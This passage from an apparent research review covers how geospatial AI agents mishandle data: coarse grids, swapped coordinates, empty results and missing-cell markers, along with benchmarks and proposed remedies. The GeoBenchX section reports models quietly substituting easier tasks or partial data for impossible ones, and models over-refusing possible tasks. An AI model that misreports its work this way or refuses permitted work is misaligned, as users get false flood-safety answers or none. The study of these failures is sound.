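A tool can return a precise-looking value from a grid that is too coarse for the question. Suppose a levee 5 metres wide stands 4 metres above flat ground and runs straight across a 30-metre cell. If the grid stores averages, the levee raises the cell's height by 5 × 4 / 30 ≈ 0.67 metres. A flood program using that grid will show water 1 metre deep flowing over the levee, although the real levee would hold back nearly 4 metres. The agent can avoid this error only by comparing the cell size with the width of the feature that the answer depends on.

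Empty results are riskier because they look like good news. Suppose an agent asks a database which official flood zones contain a house in Miami, at 25.8° north and 80.2° west. Some map formats put longitude first. If the agent gets the order wrong, the point moves to Antarctica, where there are no US flood zones, and the database correctly returns an empty list. The agent may then report "no flood hazard" for a house in one of the most flood-prone cities in the country.

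An empty list can also mean that nobody has mapped the area. Suppose a flood map covers 600 of 1,000 rural homes, and one in ten homes is at high risk in both the mapped and unmapped areas. The tool flags 60 homes and returns an empty list for the other 940. If the agent tells all 940 households that they have no flood hazard, it is right for 96% of them. But the 40 households it misleads are all among the 400 that the map doesn't cover. A tool that returned "not mapped" for those 400 would let the agent give the remaining 540 a reliable answer.

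Grids have a similar problem. Many use a number such as −9999 to mark missing cells. If nine cells have a height of 100 metres and one is missing, a program that treats the marker as a height will report an average of about −910 metres, which is obviously wrong. But a program that replaces missing cells with zero will report 90 metres, which looks plausible.

### Will a model say that it can't do the task?

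When data is missing, the safe response is often to decline the task. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) tested whether models do this by mixing 104 possible tasks with 98 that were impossible with the data and tools provided. A typical possible task asks how many people live within a kilometre of a railway in Bangladesh. The agent had 23 map and data tools, plus one for rejecting a task.

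| Model | Impossible tasks rejected | Possible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 76% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 46% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 20% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14% | 50% |

All seven models date from early 2025 or before and have since been superseded, so the percentages aren't a guide to current chatbots. Models that rejected more of the impossible tasks tended to solve fewer of the possible ones. A program that rejected everything would have got at least 98 of the 202 tasks right, or 48.5%. Only GPT-4o did better overall, at about 51%.

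Some of the wrong answers came from models that used data for only part of the area, or changed the task into one they could do. A model might, for example, estimate the flood risk of a whole valley from a map of its lower half. The instructions may have encouraged some guessing, because they told agents never to ask the user a question and to infer reasonable values where information was missing. But they also told agents to reject impossible tasks and to treat partial coverage as missing data. In ordinary use, a chatbot can ask for missing details, such as which Newport someone means.

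### Do agents pass on the quality of the data?

Even when every step is right, the answer can mislead if it leaves out the margin of error. If the mooring in the earlier example is in a zone of confidence graded B, its 2.9 metres of water could be anything from about 1.9 to 3.9 metres, so the mooring may be too shallow for a boat that needs 2.5.

No published test appears to measure whether agents read such grades and repeat them to users. Developers seem to have focused mostly on the metadata needed to make a calculation run. Li and colleagues placed all 19 GIS and satellite-image agents they reviewed at level 2 of a five-level scale. Agents at that level can plan the steps of an analysis, while level 3 would require them to choose suitable data and flag poor data for review. One agent has a module that collects a layer's metadata, including information on its columns, so that the model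 can write working code. The paper lists measuring uncertainty as a topic for future research.

*GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) describes a disaster-response system that stores the coordinate system, dates and area covered with each intermediate result, so an agent can check that a satellite image was taken after a flood and covers the right town. But the listed metadata doesn't include the size of the error in the original measurements.

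Vahdat and colleagues based their answer form on the ISO metadata standard, with fields for the period, resolution and coordinate system. The form has no separate field for accuracy, although a model could put an accuracy requirement under "other attributes". A model could therefore do well on the test without considering how accurate a depth or height needs to be.

It would be easy to test directly whether an agent uses the grade attached to a depth. A tester could have a tool return the same depth with an A1 grade in half the trials and a D grade in the other half, then ask the agent whether a boat can pass. If the replies don't change, the agent isn't using the grade. The tester could also count how many replies mention the grade.

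### Proposed remedies

Researchers have suggested many ways to prevent these failures, but most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026), a review of literature up to January 2026, found no evaluation of two obvious safeguards in a system in real use. One is tool-first grounding, which requires the model to call a map tool instead of stating a spatial fact from memory, and the other is refusal when the data are insufficient. The review draws on 52 sources and doesn't claim to be exhaustive, so it could have missed such an evaluation. Still, the later studies described here are also benchmark tests, not trials with people relying on the answers.

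Tool-first grounding has the strongest benchmark results, including the near-perfect scores on LimoBench. It ensures that an answer comes from data, but the answer can still be wrong. For example, the agent that reported 4.4 metres of water at the mooring got both of its numbers from a tool.

Automatic checks can catch some of the remaining errors. In *GeoContra*, Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026) had models write programs for 7,079 map tasks around Boston. Their software inspects each program for known mistakes, such as measuring distances in degrees. It then runs the program and checks for impossible output, such as negative travel times or missing rows. If it finds a fault, it sends the model a description of the fault so the model can fix the program.

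| Model | Programs that ran | Programs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 alone | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 with GeoContra | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 94.7% | 57.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with GeoContra | 97.6% | 81.5% |

Without GeoContra, 43% of DeepSeek's programs ran normally but broke at least one rule. One calculated negative walking times to hospitals in Watertown. The improvement is large, but the score counts programs that pass the same checks used to guide the repairs. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare every output with a correct answer. The models using GeoContra also received the rules in their first prompt, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions. The checks can catch only mistakes covered by a rule, so a depth of 4.4 metres would pass unless a rule covered vertical datums.

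Returning the datum, date and error with every value would address that gap more directly. OceanAI already reports the station, datum and time with its water levels, though its developers tested it on only 14 prompts. GeoFaham partly does the same by storing metadata. On 40 tasks about real disasters, it scored 0.940 out of 1, compared with 0.879 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its largest gains were in choosing the right data and handling places and dates, where one would expect metadata to help. But Danish and colleagues built both GeoFaham and the benchmark. GeoFaham also differs from Codex in having specialist agents and a coordinator that checks their work, so the comparison can't show how much the metadata contributed.

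Subramanian and Jain also propose rejecting data older than a set limit, though they list this idea as untested. A single limit wouldn't suit both a granite hillside and a shifting sandbar, and many datasets don't record how quickly the features they describe change.

Another proposal is to check the finished reply against the map layer it describes. Subramanian and Jain found hardly any methods for this. A basic check for numbers seems easy to build, since a program can block a reply whose figure or unit differs from what the tool returned. Checking a sentence such as "your street is safe from flooding" is much harder, because the program must work out which hazards the sentence covers and whether the map includes them all.

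The evidence that refusal helps is mixed. GeoRisk-RAG's rules for declining or adding a warning nearly eliminated falsely confident answers about the wrong place, but the rules applied to written passages, not map data. HazardWeaver's benchmark credits a refusal only when no suitable method exists, which discourages needless refusals. This matters because in GeoBenchX, the model that rejected the most impossible tasks solved only a fifth of the possible ones.

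A field trial could measure both kinds of mistake. For example, a harbour office could run an agent alongside its staff for a season without showing its answers to skippers. Staff would compare each depth with the latest soundings and record how often the agent was wrong, declined a question they could answer, or left out the survey's grade. A season would also include days when a gauge fails or a storm moves a sandbar, which a benchmark built on a fixed copy of the data can easily miss.
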